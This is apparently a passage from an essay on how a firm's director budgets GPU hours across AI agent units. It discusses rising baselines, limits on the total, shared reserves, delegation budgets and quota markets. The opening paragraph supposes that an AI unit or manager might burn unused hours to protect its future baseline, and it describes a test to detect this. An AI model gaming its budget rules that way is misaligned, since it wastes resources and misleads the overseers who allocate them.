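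By contrast, if a unit runs for years and its instructions say that unused hours will reduce its next baseline, its task alone gives it a reason to use them, because a lower baseline makes a later shortage more likely. An AI manager that the director scores on delays has the same reason to defend its team's hours. The director can test for this by running copies of a unit and telling only some of them that unused hours will reduce their next baseline. If those copies use more hours by Friday but finish no more tests, she should remove that sentence from the instructions or end the rule behind it.

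No unit in that example defends its budget, and the climb from 100 to 133 hours would be the same if no unit ever thought about next month. The director's routine is enough to cause the climb, because it turns every busy week into a permanent claim on hours.

That makes the problem easy to fix once she has seen it. Wildavsky's officials faced opposition from agencies and their allies in Congress whenever they tried to change the base. The director can lower a hundred baselines in an afternoon, and the units won't resent it. But her monthly review doesn't prompt her to. By the twelfth month it shows her eight well-supported increases, and she would need to ask about the ninety-two units that aren't on the list.

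## What a limit on the total does and does not fix

If the director had fixed the firm's total at 11,000 hours, her monthly reviews could not have raised a hundred baselines to 133 without her noticing, because she would have had to change the limit herself. But the approver objection also requires a director who sees the total, can judge it, can realistically refuse it, and can take back what she has granted. Several arrangements help with this, but each has a drawback.

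| Arrangement | What it gives the director | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the total | She sees the total, because nobody can exceed it without her | Useful work stops when needs rise above the limit |
| One plan for the whole week | She can judge the total, if the plan includes cheaper alternatives | An hour or two of her time, and units wait for her decision |
| Grants that expire | She can take hours back by not renewing them | Units use up leftovers before the deadline, and long jobs may stop halfway |
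| Shared reserve | She can refuse a unit's margin, because the unit can still borrow in a bad week | Moving hours takes time, and the reserve runs out if every unit needs it at once |
| Approver with a different model and its own data | She gets a judgment less likely to repeat the requester's mistakes | A second review of each request, and more refusals of good work |
| Allocation rule that doesn't reward inflation | Requests stay close to real needs, so she can judge them | Units with the largest needs lose most in a shortage |

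Some of these arrangements conflict. If all the grants expire together, refusing the new plan leaves the firm with no hours, and that prospect makes the director accept the largest excess. If she wants 10,500 hours, she can let that total renew automatically while the separate grants within it expire. The firm then keeps the amount she wanted even if she refuses a plan.

Sending every request to a person creates a different problem, because that person has to read them all. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, sends all review requests to the human and never lets a parent agent approve its sub-agent's request. In the example firm, the director would again have to read 500 requests a week. The protocol also deducts each sub-agent's limits from its parent's remaining budget, which software can do without her.

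### Enforcing a total through layers of agents

A limit at the top means little if each manager can hand out more than it received. *Agent Contracts* therefore requires that the budgets a parent agent gives its sub-agents never add up to more than its own:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R(parent).

The same rule applies when a sub-agent delegates further. The parent typically keeps 10% to 15% in reserve. When an agent finishes, its unused budget goes into a pool that the others can draw from.

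Suppose the example firm has a limit of 11,000 hours and keeps 1,100 in a single reserve, which leaves 99 for each unit. In any given week, about half the units will need more than 99 hours, and together they will need about 850 extra. If the units' needs are independent, the reserve will nearly always cover the extra hours, even if no unit returns any hours before the end of the week.

Ye and Tan tested their framework in four experiments, all using Gemini 2.5 models, which are now old. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. Without a token limit, the pair had up to six rounds. With a contract, they had three rounds, a 50,000-token limit and regular messages about how much remained. Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461.

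The token limit can't have caused that saving, because the reported variance under the contract is so small that no run could have reached 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the cap on rounds, the messages, or both. The pairs solved 52.9% of the problems under the contract, compared with 60.0% without it. That difference of five problems wasn't statistically significant, and the unlimited pairs used about 436,000 extra tokens for each additional problem they solved. Whether the contract was worthwhile depends on the value of a solved problem.

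In the second experiment, three agents researched 50 topics, sharing up to 100,000 tokens per topic. Their individual budgets never added up to more than the total, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor counts a call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not the current one. That 16,000-token overrun would have exceeded a 15% reserve.

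A tight limit can reduce accuracy. In the third experiment, models solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, 76% with 60 seconds and a little reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and more reasoning. In the fourth, agents wrote messages for 24 crises. Agents whose contracts set a quality threshold and a cap on rounds used 23% fewer tokens than agents without contracts, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything. None of the experiments tested how well managers divide a budget among units that ask for more.

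*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer that runs agents and checks their actions. The layer counts each charge against the agent that incurs it and every agent above it. If a unit splits its task between two sub-agents that each use 5 hours, all 10 hours also count against the unit, its manager and the firm. A unit therefore can't get past its cap by splitting its task, though it could in the rationing example.

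Before an agent acts, the software can reserve the most that the action might use, then count only what it actually used against the budget. If the software can't tell how much that was, it counts the full reservation. Zhang stresses that a budget limits how much permitted work an agent may do but doesn't make any work permissible. The counters don't track the provider's bill, so a firm could stay within them and still receive a surprising invoice. His evaluation tested safety and recovery after crashes, but not whether the system saves money. It recorded no unauthorized actions in 33 scripted tasks.

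Small errors in the bookkeeping can defeat either design. If two agents share a counter, both can see that 100 tokens remain and each spend 80. When *Token Budgets* tested a shared counter without a lock to prevent this, agents overshot the budget in 30 of 30 runs. They never did with any of three safer designs, including an ordinary counter with a lock. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave its sub-agent −10 ended up with 10 more. Its developers have since fixed this.

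A firm can also overspend when every allocation is correct. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a grant that allows two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The controller assumes that A has failed and refunds its payment to the parent, and B spends the refund. Then A's original payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a grant for two. Zhu and Wang's method counts an uncertain payment against the budget until there is proof of what happened. If the proof never comes, the firm permanently loses that part of its budget.

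They also prove that agents cut off from the rest of the system can safely keep spending only what they already hold exclusively. These agents can't draw on a shared reserve, so a unit whose work can't wait for a connection has good reason to keep some margin of its own.

Reserving for the worst case also ties up resources. The default method in *Token Budgets* reserved four to six times what calls actually cost. If GPU jobs worked the same way, a 10-hour job would hold at least 40 hours of GPU time until it finished. Counting tokens exactly nearly eliminated the over-reservation but added roughly one to two seconds to each spending decision.

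*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that checks all the sub-budgets together before any agent starts work. The method suits a director who approves whole plans, but she has to know in advance which agents will delegate to which.

### The example firm's totals

The table below combines the firm's totals from earlier calculations. Expected use is 10,000 hours a week in every row. The cost column assumes an hour is worth $5 elsewhere.

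| How the firm holds its spare hours | Hours held a week | Weekly cost of hours above 10,000 | Average need left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-hour margin for each unit | 13,000 | $15,000 | 59 hours |
| Baselines that only rise, after 12 reviews, plus the same margins | about 16,300 | $31,500 | 2 hours |
| One shared reserve, if needs are independent | about 10,300 | $1,500 | 6 hours |
| One shared reserve, if the correlation is 0.3 | about 11,660 | $8,300 | 32 hours |

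Adding the rising baselines to separate margins costs $16,500 more a week and prevents about $1,100 of delay. A shared reserve costs less than either arrangement and leaves less need uncovered than separate margins do, even at a correlation of 0.3.

A limit could stop the firm from reaching 16,300 hours, but it doesn't create a shared reserve. A limit of 13,000 hours would let every unit keep its margin, so the managers could follow the rule in *Agent Contracts* exactly and the firm would still hold 3,000 spare hours.

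### Choosing the limit

To choose a better limit, the director has to know how much the firm needs. Most of what she knows about that comes from the units' own requests and logs, and both can overstate the need.

She can get better evidence by setting up a shared reserve, lowering the limit and recording how often the reserve runs out. If an hour is worth $5 elsewhere, the right limit under the newsvendor rule leaves the firm short in about one week in four. At a correlation of 0.3, that limit is about 10,750 hours. The 11,660 hours in the table cover 93 weeks in 100, which is more protection than these prices justify.

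A limit that leads to a shortage one week in four may look too low even when it is right. Suppose the director raises it by 100 hours after every shortage. Starting from 10,750 hours, the limit will reach about 11,500 within a year and then rise more slowly, although the firm's needs haven't changed. The extra 750 hours cost $3,750 a week and save about $2,400 in delays. She sees the total, could refuse and has evidence for each increase, but the limit still ends up too high. The approver objection is right about this case, because the mistake is hers.

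Setting the limit too low can cost more than setting it too high. If the firm's work grows by a fifth while the limit stays at 10,750, the units will need about 12,000 hours and go without about 1,250. The shortfall saves $6,250 of compute a week but causes $25,000 of delay. Holding 1,250 hours too many would cost $6,250. A director who isn't sure how much the work will grow should set the limit above her best estimate, as long as she doesn't treat this year's limit as next year's estimate.

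Limits also affect how much units gain by exaggerating their needs. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) examined a planner who divides resources on the assumption that everyone reports their needs truthfully. Exaggerating helped little when resources were very scarce, because the planner limited even high requests, or when they were abundant, because everyone got what they needed. The gain was largest between these extremes. A limit that restricts units in some weeks but not others probably falls in that range, so the director may need an allocation rule that rewards honesty, such as an equal cap.

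Even then, AI units may not respond to the rule as the theory predicts. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested models in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Whether they did so depended on the model.

### Hours in the wrong hands

A firm can hold the right number of hours and still give them to the wrong units. Google used to assign chips for training AI models to its business units for a quarter or half a year at a time. In *Quota Marketplace*, Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) explain that company planners knew the business goals but not the details of each request, while engineers knew the details but couldn't compare projects across the company. The director and her units have the same problem when she divides hours among them.

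Google's newer system gives teams credits, and about once a minute software sets a price that matches requests to available chips. Each team receives the number of chips it asked for or the number its bid can buy, whichever is smaller. Once a team's bid is the limit, asking for more chips doesn't get it any more. Google also fixes each business unit's total purchasing power, so if a unit's administrators issue twice as many credits, each credit is worth half as much. An AI manager under this system could favour one unit over another, but it couldn't increase its whole team's share by issuing more credits.

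Sivan and colleagues compared two pools of the same chip type, each with hundreds of thousands of chips. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market pool and 75% in the conventional one. Jobs running on allocations that reflected company priorities occupied about 87% and 42%, and other jobs ran on whatever was free. The market can reclaim chips within minutes, so teams that kept spare chips for surges in customer traffic could lend them out. Over ten weeks, these loans and newly delivered chips added at least 25% to the market's capacity. But the market interrupts jobs more often than fixed allocations do. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the teams using each pool may differ. Most of the people reporting it work at Google.

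Occupied chips may also do little work. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored a GPU cluster for ten days. Jobs that needed several GPUs waited in the queue for a median of two days, while the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity.

A simpler remedy is to lend out unused allocations. *DeepShare* (2026) lets teams borrow idle GPU quota that its owners can reclaim. It judges whether a team has its fair share by comparing what the team holds with its quota or its current demand, whichever is smaller, so a team gains nothing by claiming to need more than its quota. Borrowing, combined with better job ordering and GPU sharing, cut queueing delays by 31% compared with the system's basic allocation method alone.

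The director cannot use any of these systems to work out how many hours the firm should hold. Google's market divides whatever chips are available. Deng, Fikioris and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart*, point out that such credits have no value outside the market and that someone outside it decides how many each team gets. If the price in the example firm rose from two credits an hour to three, the director would know that hours had become scarcer, but not whether another one was worth $5.

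A limit on the total would also leave some old advantages in place. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two teams have 2 credits each, but one gets 4 units of the resource while the other gets 8 because its division already owns some.

Dividing the total poorly also creates pressure to raise the limit. Suppose the director holds the firm to 10,300 hours and the managers give each unit 103, with no lending. In an average week, some units are short by a total of about 660 hours while others leave about 960 idle. The managers accurately report the shortage, and the director raises the limit. If she keeps raising it until the average shortage falls to 59 hours, each unit will have 130 hours and the firm will be back at 13,000.
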